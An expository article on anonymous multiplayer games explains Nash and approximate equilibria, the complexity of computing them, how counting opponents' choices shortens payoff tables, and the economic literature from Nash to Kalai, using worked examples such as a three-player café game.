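# Anonymous games and the case for short descriptions of multiplayer games

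## Multiplayer games, equilibria and the size of a payoff table

In an anonymous game, each player's payoff depends on her own choice and on how many others make each choice, but not on who they are. Daskalakis (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria*, gives the example of a driver choosing a route between two towns. Her travel time depends on her route and on the traffic, but not on which drivers are in it. Auctions and markets are somewhat similar. Computer scientists became interested in anonymous games partly because a general game with a hundred players is too large to write down, while an anonymous one with few strategies is not.

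### A game for three players

A game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Each player chooses independently and wants to maximize her own payoff.

Three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Cleo, each decide whether to go to a small café this evening or stay away. Staying away is worth 1/2 to each of them, whatever the others do. Going is worth 1 to Ann and to Ben, unless all three go, in which case the café is too crowded and going is worth 0 to them. Cleo wants to play a card game that needs three people, so going is worth 1 to her if both others go and 0 otherwise. The full payoff table has one row for each combination of choices.

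| Ann | Ben | Cleo | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Cleo's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | go | go | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| go | go | stay | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| go | stay | go | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| go | stay | stay | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| stay | go | go | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| stay | go | stay | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| stay | stay | go | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| stay | stay | stay | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A player who chooses one entry from her list plays a pure strategy. If she chooses at random, with probabilities she has picked, she plays a mixed strategy and cares about her average, or expected, payoff. Daskalakis favours reading these probabilities as long-run frequencies. On this reading, people in these roles meet the same situation repeatedly, and the mixed strategy is how often they choose each entry. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. A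 Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which everybody is playing a best response, so no one can gain by changing only her own strategy.

No row of the café table is an equilibrium. If all three go, Ann would do better at home. If only Ann and Ben go, Cleo would do better by joining them. If Cleo goes and at least one of the others stays home, she would do better at home. In the remaining rows, Cleo is at home and at most one of Ann and Ben is out, and whichever of those two is at home would do better at the café.

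Mixing solves the problem. Suppose Ann always goes, while Ben and Cleo each decide by tossing a fair coin. When Ben goes, he finds a full café half the time, so going is worth 1/2 to him, the same as staying. When Cleo goes, she finds both of the others there half the time, so she is indifferent too. Ann is better off going, because the café is full only if both coins come up "go", which gives her an expected payoff of 3/4. Nobody can improve alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Exchanging the roles of Ann and Ben gives another. In the only other equilibrium, each player goes with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71. The chance that any given pair both go is then exactly 1/2, so everyone is indifferent.

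The number 1/√2 is irrational, so no fraction expresses it exactly. Here an algorithm could avoid this problem by returning one of the coin-tossing equilibria. But Daskalakis notes that Nash had already found three-player games in which every equilibrium is irrational. An algorithm that must give its answer in fractions can therefore, in general, only find something close to an equilibrium.

### Two notions of a near-equilibrium

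Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, as they do at the café. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can raise her expected payoff by more than ε by changing her strategy alone. Daskalakis remarks that if ε is smaller than the smallest coin in circulation, the players might not even notice what they are missing. A well-supported ε-equilibrium is stricter, because every pure strategy that a player uses with any positive probability must give her an expected payoff within ε of her best response's.

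The difference appears when a player occasionally uses a bad strategy. Suppose we change the equilibrium in which Ann always goes, so that she stays at home with probability 0.04. Staying is worth 1/2 to her and going is worth 3/4, so she loses only 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 on average. Her absences make going worth 0.52 to Ben and 0.48 to Cleo, compared with 0.50 for staying. Both still toss a coin, so each makes the worse choice half the time and also loses 0.01 on average. The three strategies together form a 0.01-approximate equilibrium, but they form a well-supported one only for ε of at least 0.25, because Ann sometimes uses a strategy that is 0.25 worse than her best one.

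Liu (2026) states the general rule in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*. If a player uses a strategy with probability γ and its payoff is d lower than that of her best response, the approximate condition ensures only that γd is at most ε, so d can be as large as ε/γ. We can therefore deduce how good a strategy is from a near-equilibrium only if the player uses it often enough.

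In the café example, taking away Ann's four per cent is enough to repair the equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, prove that an efficient repair always exists, though it loses some accuracy. For n players with payoffs of at most 1, their method turns an ε-approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one with error √ε × (√ε + 1 + 4(n − 1)). This error is tolerable for two or three players if ε is small. With a hundred players, however, a well-supported error of 0.1 requires an initial ε of about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

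Both notions concern the players' incentives. Finding probabilities close to those of some exact equilibrium is a different problem. Its complexity class is FIXPₐ, a variant of FIXP, the class that captures the computation of exact equilibria.

### What counts as a fast algorithm

Economists use the Nash equilibrium to predict what people will do, but the prediction is less credible if finding the equilibrium takes longer than anyone has. Daskalakis and colleagues doubt that a market could reach an equilibrium that a laptop cannot compute.

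Computer scientists measure the speed of an algorithm against the length of its input, the number of symbols it takes to write the problem down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. If the number of steps grows as the cube of the length, an input twice as long takes about eight times as many steps. With exponential growth, adding just a few symbols can multiply the steps by eight, so the algorithm soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer.

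Many problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, even though a proposed answer can be checked quickly. Lance Fortnow's example, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. It is easy to check a given group, but no known method of finding one is much faster than trying all the groups. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

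Finding a Nash equilibrium does not fit this scheme, because an equilibrium always exists. In 1951 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, possibly a mixed one. Daskalakis and colleagues observe that the hardest problems in NP seem to draw much of their difficulty from the possibility that no solution exists, and that trying to reduce one of them to equilibrium-finding soon leads to an implausible conclusion. Suppose a fast translation turned every logical formula into a game, and any equilibrium of the game revealed whether some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it. For a formula that no assignment satisfies, an equilibrium would then be a short, easily checked proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Complexity theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has such a proof.

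The class that does fit is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991. It is defined by a problem about a network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. A short program computes the neighbours of any junction, and the number of junctions may be exponential in the length of the program. Given a junction with a street leading out and none leading in, the task is to find another junction where a route begins or ends. One must exist, because the route from the given junction can neither go on for ever nor loop back on itself, but following it may take exponentially many steps. PPAD consists of the search problems that reduce to this one. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for each of them. Most complexity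 theorists believe that no such algorithm exists.

Papadimitriou conjectured that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved this for four players, and two teams then independently proved it for three. The two-player case is PPAD-complete too, and Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) give the full proof in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. Many had expected this case to be easier, since a two-player game with rational payoffs always has a rational equilibrium and the old Lemke-Howson algorithm seems to find one quickly in practice.

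### Approximation as a way out

If exact equilibria are hard to find, one can look for approximate ones. A polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, finds an ε-approximate equilibrium for any fixed ε > 0 in time polynomial in the length of the input. The exponent may grow as ε shrinks, so a running time of L^(1/ε) on an input of length L qualifies, even though it is L^100 when ε = 0.01. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS, must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε, which rules out such growth.

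A fast approximation scheme is unlikely for general games, even with two players. Chen and colleagues show that when each player has s strategies, finding an equilibrium with error 1/s is PPAD-complete. An FPTAS could reach that error in polynomial time, so none exists unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, also rules out a PTAS, under the stronger assumption that the street-network problem takes nearly exponential time. Under that assumption, any algorithm that finds an equilibrium with error ε, for some fixed ε, needs about s^(log s) steps, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial.

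The remaining option is approximation with a fixed and rather large error. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the smallest error known polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee is about 0.31 for two players and about 0.5 for three, and that it approaches 1 as the number of players grows. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 1 is no guarantee at all. Deng and colleagues also prove, under Rubinstein's assumption, that no single error below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players.

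### How long the table is

Deng and colleagues hold the number of players fixed and measure running time against the length of the complete payoff table. That measure is natural for a game with two or three players, since one would describe such a game by giving its table, but it becomes strange as the number of players grows.

If each of n players has s strategies, there are s × s × … × s = sⁿ combinations of choices. Each combination needs a payoff for every player, so the explicit table holds n × sⁿ numbers. For the café, this gives the 3 × 2³ = 24 payoffs in the table above. With two strategies per player, the table grows as follows.

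| Players | Combinations of choices | Numbers in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 32 billion |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 1.27 × 10³² |

With two strategies each, every additional player more than doubles the table. The table for thirty players would fit on an ordinary hard disk, but a machine writing a billion entries a second would need about four million billion years to finish the one for a hundred. Adding strategies makes the table grow much more slowly. Two players with a hundred strategies each need only 2 × 100² = 20,000 numbers, because increasing s raises the base while the exponent stays at two.

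A game in which a hundred drivers choose between two roads is ordinary, and small compared with a market or a city. But its payoff table is too large for anyone to write down or for an algorithm to read in full. An algorithm for such a game therefore needs a shorter description of it as input.

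## How counting players shortens the payoff table

In the café game, Ann's payoff depends on whether she goes and how many of the other two go, but not on which of them go. She can go or not, and zero, one or two of the others can go, so the eight rows of the payoff table contain only six different situations for her. The same is true for Ben and Cleo, so the whole game fits into a smaller table.

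| Choice | No other goes | One other goes | Both others go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann goes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann stays | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben goes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben stays | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cleo goes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo stays | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This table holds 18 payoffs instead of 24, which is a small reduction. But with a hundred neighbours, the same step replaces about 10³² payoffs with 20,000.

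### Two definitions of anonymity

In an anonymous game, all n players choose from the same s strategies. Player p's payoff uₚ(a, h) depends only on her own strategy a and a histogram h, which lists how many of her opponents choose each strategy. The s counts in h add up to n − 1. The payoff function can differ from player to player, so two players can receive different payoffs for the same strategy against the same histogram.

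*Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2007) uses the decision whether to attend an academic conference to show how players' preferences can differ. One person likes a meeting of 200 best, then a crowd of 1,000, then a workshop of 20. Another ranks the three in the opposite order. Both can be players in the same anonymous game, as long as neither cares whether their friends are coming. The game would not be anonymous if Cleo wanted to play cards with Ann in particular, because she would then value "Ann goes, Ben stays" and "Ben goes, Ann stays" differently, although one other person goes in both cases.

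Some authors call a game anonymous if a player's payoff stays the same however her opponents exchange their choices among themselves, as long as her own choice stays fixed. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games*, prove that this definition describes the same games as the one based on counts.

Exchanging opponents' choices does not change how many people make each choice, so a payoff that depends only on these counts stays the same. Conversely, suppose a player's payoff stays the same under every rearrangement of the opponents' choices. If two lists of choices have the same histogram, such as A, B, A, C and C, A, A, B, then each strategy appears equally often in both, and we can pair each choice in one list with an identical choice in the other. The lists are rearrangements of each other, so they give the player the same payoff. We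 can therefore record one payoff for each histogram instead of one for each list.

Brandt, Fischer and Holzer had already stated the equivalence in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium* (2006) and treated it as easy to verify. Kara and Başar wrote out the argument because no complete proof seemed to be available.

### Counting the entries

We can count the histograms by drawing the n − 1 opponents as dots in a row and using s − 1 bars to group them by strategy, in order. With four opponents and three strategies, the row ••|•|• means that two opponents choose the first strategy, one chooses the second and one chooses the third. Every histogram corresponds to exactly one row of n + s − 2 symbols, and we fix the row by choosing which s − 1 positions hold bars. There are therefore C(n + s − 2, s − 1) histograms, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of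 a.

Each player has one payoff for each of her s strategies against each histogram, which makes s × C(n + s − 2, s − 1) numbers per player. The whole game takes

n × s × C(n + s − 2, s − 1)

numbers. In Kara and Başar's example, five agents choose among three actions. Each agent faces C(6, 2) = 15 histograms and has 45 payoffs, compared with 3⁵ = 243 in the explicit table. The difference matters in their setting because the agents play the game repeatedly and have to discover their payoffs by trying things out. In simulations, agents who kept track of counts settled down faster than agents who kept track of individuals. Kara and Başar recommend the method for groups that are too large for the explicit table but too small to treat as a continuous crowd.

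If s is fixed and n grows, the number of histograms grows as nˢ⁻¹, because each of the first s − 1 counts can take up to n values and the last count is whatever remains. The total number of payoffs for all n players is therefore of order nˢ. In 2007, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou bounded the number of histograms by nˢ, as if all s counts could vary freely, which gave a looser total of order nˢ⁺¹. In *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2008), they gave the exponent as s. With two strategies the total is exactly 2n², as Goldberg and Turchetta note in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014). For a hundred players, the formula gives the following sizes.

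| Strategies | Numbers in the short table | Numbers in the explicit table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | about 1.3 × 10³² |
| 3 | 1,515,000 | about 5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 5 | about 2.2 billion | about 8 × 10⁷¹ |
| 10 | about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁰² |

A machine that writes a billion entries a second would finish the short table for three strategies in under two milliseconds, but would need about 45 days for the one with ten.

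### Where the saving fails

Counting players saves nothing in a two-player game. A histogram of one opponent shows exactly what that opponent chose, so the short table has the same 2s² numbers as the explicit one. Brandt and colleagues observe that anonymity places no restriction on two-player games, since we can always add dummy strategies to give both players the same number. The hard two-player games of Chen, Deng and Teng are therefore anonymous games too. When the number of strategies is not bounded, no algorithm can be fast on every anonymous game unless all of PPAD is easy.

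Swapping n and s in the formula for the short table doesn't change the result. A game with three players and a hundred strategies each needs 1,515,000 numbers, the same as a game with a hundred players and three strategies each. But the explicit table for the three-player game has only three million entries, so anonymity shrinks it by about half. The savings are large when there are many players and few strategies.

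When the number of strategies grows with the number of players, even the short table becomes exponentially long. If there are as many strategies as players, adding one of each multiplies the number of histograms by nearly four. A hundred players with a hundred strategies need about 2.3 × 10⁶² numbers. The explicit table needs far more, 10²⁰², but both are too long to write out. Brandt and colleagues conclude that the short table stays polynomial for anonymous games in general only if some constant bounds the number of strategies. A long strategy list also weakens anonymity, because players can reveal who they are through what they choose, so any game can be turned into an anonymous one.

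The table can still be too large to manage when the number of strategies is fixed. A game with a thousand players and ten strategies needs about 3 × 10²⁵ numbers in its table, which the machine above would take some 900 million years to write down. The table's size is nevertheless polynomial in the number of players, because the exponent stays at ten however many players join. Goldberg and Turchetta acknowledge that a polynomial table may be inconveniently large, and they study algorithms that look up only a small part of it.

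Some games with many strategies have a much simpler structure than the general formula allows for. Suppose a thousand drivers choose among ten roads and each cares only about the number of other drivers on her own road. That number lies between 0 and 999, so each driver has 1,000 payoffs per road, and describing the game takes 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 10 million numbers. The histogram also records the traffic on the other nine roads, which does not affect the driver's payoff.

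### Symmetric games and types of player

In a symmetric game, all players have the same payoff function, so one table is enough for everyone. With a hundred players and two strategies, that table has 200 numbers, a hundredth of what an anonymous game needs. The café game is anonymous but not symmetric, because Cleo's payoffs differ from those of Ann and Ben.

The names vary from paper to paper. Brandt and colleagues use "weakly symmetric" for the games called anonymous here, and "strongly symmetric" for the symmetric ones. They reserve "anonymous" for games in which a player's payoff depends only on how many of the n players, herself included, choose each strategy. Goldberg and Turchetta call these games self-anonymous. A voter who cares only about the result of an election in which all votes count equally has payoffs of this kind. Ann's payoffs are different, because when exactly two people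 are at the café, she gets 1 if she is one of them and 1/2 if she is at home. If two strategies are available, a self-anonymous player needs only n + 1 payoffs, one for each possible total, instead of 2n.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou relax anonymity a little by letting the players fall into a few types, such as colleagues, students and big shots. A player's payoff may then depend on how many players of each type choose each strategy, but not on which ones.

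Suppose that fifty car drivers and fifty lorry drivers choose between two roads, and everyone minds lorries more than cars. A car driver has 49 other cars and 50 lorries to consider. The number of other cars on the first road can take 50 values and the number of lorries 51, which makes 50 × 51 = 2,550 combinations. Lorry drivers face the same number of combinations. Multiplying by two roads and a hundred drivers gives a table of 510,000 entries, compared with 20,000 if all the drivers were of one type. With four types of 25 drivers each, the table has about 88 million entries.

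With t types, each type adds s − 1 free counts, so the table grows as n to the power t(s − 1) + 1. The number of types multiplies all of the exponent except the added 1. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou report that the number of types also multiplies the exponent in the running times of their algorithms. If every player is her own type, each histogram records one named player's choice, and the table is again the explicit one.

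In their 2008 paper, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou also allow "extended families", small groups whose members may care about particular relatives while treating everyone else anonymously. They remark that essentially any further extension makes the problem intractable.

### Expected payoffs from the short table

The short table would be of little use if an algorithm had to expand it before using it, because a single entry can stand for very many situations. With a hundred players and two strategies, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways for 50 of a player's 99 opponents to choose the first strategy, and all of these share one entry.

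Brandt and colleagues warn that combinations of strategies with the same histogram can differ in other respects. In one of their examples, three players have two strategies each, and the only equilibrium is for the first player to choose the second strategy while the others choose the first. If the first player swaps strategies with another player, the histogram of all three players stays the same, but the new combination is not an equilibrium. An algorithm that searches the histograms for an equilibrium must therefore also work out which player should choose which strategy.

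When players use mixed strategies, a player has to know the expected payoff of each of her strategies to find a best response. By definition, this expected payoff is a sum over all combinations of her opponents' choices, with each payoff weighted by that combination's probability. For a hundred players and two strategies, the sum has 2⁹⁹ terms, or about 6 × 10²⁹. But *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) points out that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the sum when the number of strategies is constant.

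The first of the calculation's two steps is to group the terms by histogram. Combinations with the same histogram have the same payoff, so we can add up their probabilities and multiply by that payoff once. If Pr(h) is the total probability of histogram h, the expected payoff of strategy a is the sum of uₚ(a, h) × Pr(h) over all histograms. Kara and Başar prove this identity as a second lemma. A player who knows the distribution of the histogram can therefore ignore which opponent chose which strategy.

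The second step is to compute that distribution without listing the combinations. We do this with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. Here the smaller problems have fewer opponents, and we add opponents one at a time.

Take two strategies, going and staying, and suppose that opponent j goes with probability qⱼ. Let Pⱼ(r) be the probability that exactly r of the first j opponents go. There are two ways for this to happen. Either r of the earlier opponents go and opponent j stays, or r − 1 of them go and opponent j joins them. Since the opponents choose independently,

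Pⱼ(r) = (1 − qⱼ) × Pⱼ₋₁(r) + qⱼ × Pⱼ₋₁(r − 1).

We start with P₀(0) = 1, because with no opponents the count is certainly zero.

Suppose a fourth neighbour, Dora, hears about the café and expects the other three to go with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The distribution builds up as follows.

| Opponents included | 0 go | 1 goes | 2 go | 3 go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
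| First two (1/2, 1/3) | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | – |
| All three (1/2, 1/3, 1/4) | 6/24 | 11/24 | 6/24 | 1/24 |

The 11/24 in the last row, for example, is the sum of two cases. In the first, exactly one of the first two opponents goes (probability 3/6) and the third stays away (probability 3/4), which contributes 9/24. In the second, neither of the first two goes (probability 2/6) and the third does (probability 1/4), which contributes 2/24.

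Now suppose going is worth 0 to Dora if she is alone, 1 if one other person is there, 1/2 if two others are and 0 if all three are. Her expected payoff from going is 11/24 × 1 + 6/24 × 1/2 = 14/24, or about 0.58. If staying home is worth 1/2, going is her best response.

Multiplying polynomials gives the same probabilities. Each opponent contributes a factor (1 − qⱼ) + qⱼz, where the power of z counts the people who go. The three factors multiply out to (1 + z)(2 + z)(3 + z)/24 = (6 + 11z + 6z² + z³)/24, and the coefficients are the last row of the table. The factors can be multiplied in any order, as expected in a game where the opponents' identities do not matter.

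A player's expected payoff can depend on the whole distribution of the number of people who go, not just on the average, which is the sum of the probabilities. Liu gives an example with two opponents. If each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go, the average number who go is 1. It is also 1 if one of them always goes and the other never does. But the probability that both go is 1/4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a player like Cleo, who needs both of them for her card game, would get different expected payoffs. Probabilists call the distribution of this count a Poisson binomial distribution or, for the histogram with more than two strategies, a Poisson multinomial distribution.

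With more strategies, the same method stores a probability for every histogram instead of every count. When the method adds an opponent, the new probability of each histogram is a sum of s terms, one for each strategy that opponent might have chosen. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou estimate that computing one expected payoff takes about s × nˢ operations. The fractions get longer as their denominators multiply, from 2 to 6 to 24 in Dora's case, but the number of digits grows only in proportion to the number of players.

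For a player with 99 opponents and two strategies, the method computes 5,049 probabilities instead of 2⁹⁹ products. With three strategies, it computes 171,699 probabilities instead of about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ products. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) use the same kind of calculation in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* for games in which players choose sets of roads or other resources. They treat it as one instance of what they call the polynomial expectation property.

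An algorithm can therefore check a proposed equilibrium directly from the short table. For each player, it computes the probability distribution over histograms of the other players' choices, then compares the expected payoffs of the player's own strategies. For a hundred players with two strategies each, this takes about half a million probability updates and uses each of the 20,000 payoffs once. This gives each player's largest possible gain from deviating, and the largest of these gains is the smallest ε for which the profile is an ε-approximate equilibrium.

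## Anonymous games in economics, 1950 to 2004

Economists and mathematicians studied anonymous games because they wanted realistic models of markets and crowds. They asked when such a model has an equilibrium and how far to trust that equilibrium as a prediction. This work began decades before computer scientists counted the numbers in the games' payoff tables.

### Nash on symmetric games

Nash built on the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had analysed two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player of such a game can guarantee herself a certain payoff by playing well, and the two guaranteed payoffs add up to zero. In a symmetric game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the two payoffs must also be equal, so both are zero.

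In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), Nash allows any finite number of players and any payoffs. He defines a symmetry as a relabelling of the players and their strategies that preserves the payoffs. He proves that every finite game has an equilibrium that all of its symmetries leave unchanged. In a symmetric game, exchanging any two players is a symmetry, so there is an equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy.

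The proof reuses a map from Nash's general existence proof. For each player and each pure strategy, the map computes how much she would gain by switching to that strategy, counting a loss as zero. It adds these gains to her current probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. The profiles that the map leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem ensures that there is at least one. If all players of a symmetric game use the same mixed strategy, they have the same gains, so the map gives them all the same new strategy. Brouwer's theorem therefore also applies to the map restricted to profiles of identical strategies, and gives a fixed point among them.

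Swapping Ann and Ben leaves the café game unchanged. They play the same strategy in only one equilibrium, where everyone goes with probability 1/√2. A search for symmetric equilibria would therefore miss the game's two equilibria with rational probabilities.

Nash also solved a simplified three-player poker game by hand. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.31. He remarked that much more complex games might require approximate computational methods.

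### A continuum of players

One driver hardly affects the traffic in a city. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, takes this to the limit by assuming a continuum of players, as many as there are points on a line, each with zero weight. He extends Nash's existence theorem to such games. He also proves that an equilibrium in pure strategies exists under a form of anonymity, in which a player's payoff depends only on her own choice and on the share of players making each choice.

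To see why anonymity helps, suppose that in equilibrium many players with the same preferences each toss a fair coin to choose between two roads. They must be indifferent between the roads, so we can instead send half of them down each road without any coins. The traffic stays the same, so all payoffs stay the same and nobody wants to switch. If payoffs depended on who was on which road, some players might want to switch after this change.

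A finite group of players cannot always be divided exactly. Suppose Ann wants to take the same road as Ben, while Ben wants to avoid her. If each picks a road without randomizing, one of them will always want to switch. Now suppose there is a continuum of players, half of whom want the busier road and half the quieter one. If half of each group takes each road, the roads are equally busy and no one wants to switch.

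In *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984), Andreu Mas-Colell restated Schmeidler's model in terms of distributions, so that it no longer needs to assign a strategy to each player. Carmona and Podczeck (2020) proved a similar result for large finite games: with finitely many strategies, and for all but exceptional distributions of payoff functions, every sufficiently large anonymous game has a pure equilibrium, as in Schmeidler's model.

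Matthias Blonski's *Anonymous games with binary actions* (1999) deals with a continuum of players who each have two strategies. The crowd's behavior can then be described by the share x of players who choose the first strategy. Leaving ties aside, x is an equilibrium if exactly a share x of the players want the first strategy when a share x choose it. There can be several equilibria. For example, if everyone wants to follow the majority, the whole crowd can settle on either strategy. Blonski therefore studied how to select among equilibria as well as characterize them, both for populations with identical payoffs and for those with differing payoffs. In 2000 he turned to the pure equilibria of finite anonymous games.

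### Rosenthal's potential function

Also in 1973, Robert Rosenthal described congestion games, which have pure equilibria for any finite number of players. Each player chooses a combination of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. When m players use resource k, each receives Sₖ(m) from it, and a player's payoff is the sum of these amounts over the resources she uses. If everyone chooses a single resource from the same list, the game is a symmetric anonymous game.

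Let nₖ be the number of players who use resource k. Rosenthal's potential function is

P = Σₖ [Sₖ(1) + Sₖ(2) + … + Sₖ(nₖ)].

Suppose one player changes her route while the others keep theirs. For each road she leaves, the sum loses its last term, Sₖ(nₖ), which was her payoff there. For each road she joins, the sum gains the term Sₖ(nₖ + 1), which is now her payoff there. Roads on both routes contribute no change. P therefore changes by exactly as much as her total payoff.

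There are finitely many combinations of choices, so at least one of them maximizes P. No player can gain by deviating from it, since her gain would raise P further, so it is a pure equilibrium. Players who take turns improving their own payoffs must also reach an equilibrium eventually, because every move raises P and so no combination can recur. The argument holds even if payoffs do not fall as a road fills up.

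Suppose Cleo gives up cards and comes to like the café on the same terms as Ann and Ben. P is then 1.5 if nobody goes, 2 if one neighbour goes, 2.5 if two go and 2 if all three go. P is highest when two go, so each of the three possible pairs of guests is a pure equilibrium. If the third neighbour joins them, P falls by 1/2, the amount that neighbour loses by going. The other two lose 1 each, but P excludes these losses, so it differs from the players' total payoff.

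### Players who mind crowds differently

Rosenthal's argument works only if all users of a road receive the same payoff from it. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, drops this requirement but adds two others. Each player chooses only one resource, and her payoff from it must never rise as the number of its users grows. Milchtaich proves that every such game has a pure equilibrium. The original café game shows why the second condition matters. Cleo's payoff from going rises when the café fills up, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

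One of Milchtaich's applications is to animals choosing where to feed. In a 1979 experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski, six sticklebacks received food from the two ends of a tank. On average, they divided themselves between the ends in proportion to the food supply, so no fish could eat faster by moving. Milchtaich's theorem covers any number of animals and feeding sites, even if the animals prefer different foods or fear different predators.

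He builds the equilibrium by adding players one at a time. Suppose some drivers are in equilibrium and another arrives. She takes her best road, which now has one extra user. If a driver on that road would now prefer a different one, she moves to her best alternative, which then has the extra user. Someone on that road may then want to move, and so on. At every stage, one road has one more user than in the old equilibrium and all the others have the same number.

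No driver moves twice in this chain. When a driver moves, her new road is as full as it will get and the other roads are as empty as they will get. She prefers the new road even then, so she will stay on it. The chain must therefore stop, and the result is an equilibrium. Drivers who moved don't want to switch, and neither do those on the road with the extra user, or the chain would continue. Everyone else shares her road with as many drivers as before, and her alternatives are no emptier, so she has no reason to switch either.

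When the k-th driver arrives, the chain has at most k steps, including her own choice. Building an equilibrium for n drivers therefore takes at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps. For a thousand drivers, that is at most 500,500.

If all the drivers are present from the start and take turns switching to their best road, they may keep repeating the same sequence of moves. In Milchtaich's example, three drivers choose among roads A, B and C. Each has a favourite road, worth 2/3 if she is alone there and −1/3 if she shares it with one other driver. Her second choice is worth 1/3 alone and −1/6 shared, and the remaining road is worth −10. The favourites of drivers 1, 2 and 3 are C, A and B, and their second choices are B, C and A.

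| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Next move | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | Driver 1 to C | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| C | A | A | Driver 2 to C | −1/3 to −1/6 |
| C | C | A | Driver 3 to B | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| C | C | B | Driver 1 to B | −1/3 to −1/6 |
| B | C | B | Driver 2 to A | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| B | A | B | Driver 3 to A | −1/3 to −1/6 |

The last move restores the first row. No potential function exists for this game, since it would have to rise six times and end where it began. But the cycle depends on the order of moves. If driver 2 moves first, she takes road C for herself and no one wants to switch roads. Milchtaich proves that from any starting point some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium, so drivers who move in random order reach one with probability 1.

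With two roads, a cycle is impossible. The driver whose move makes the second road as full as it ever gets prefers that road at its most crowded to the first road at its least crowded. She therefore never goes back, but a cycle would require her to.

If some fish eat faster than others, the game is no longer anonymous, because a fish's payoff depends on which competitors share its patch as well as on how many there are. Milchtaich shows that such a game may have no pure equilibrium when there are more than two patches.

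### Large games and the order of play

The equilibria of a game can change if some players see what others have done before they choose, and economists often do not know who will move first or who will see what. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, shows that this hardly matters in many large games, because the equilibria of the simultaneous game remain approximate equilibria when players move in sequence, learn leaked information, make commitments or announcements, or revise their choices repeatedly.

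In an example from the paper's 2002 draft, each player chooses between two computers, I and M, and is equally likely to prefer either. She gets 0.1 for choosing her favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of opponents who choose the same computer. Everyone choosing their favourite is an equilibrium. It is no longer one when two players move in turn, because if the first chooses the computer the second likes less, the second gets 0.9 by copying her and only 0.1 by choosing her own favourite.

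In a large population, a player rarely benefits from seeing the others' choices. A player who likes M regrets choosing it only if more than 5/9 of her opponents chose I. If her opponents all choose their favourites, this happens about 14 per cent of the time with 100 opponents and about once in 4,500 games with 1,000.

Kalai's theorem covers games with finitely many types of player and finitely many actions. For any ε > 0, there are constants A and B, with B less than 1, such that in games with at least m players, the probability that some player can ever gain more than ε by deviating is at most A × Bᵐ. The same constants work for every equilibrium and every order of play.

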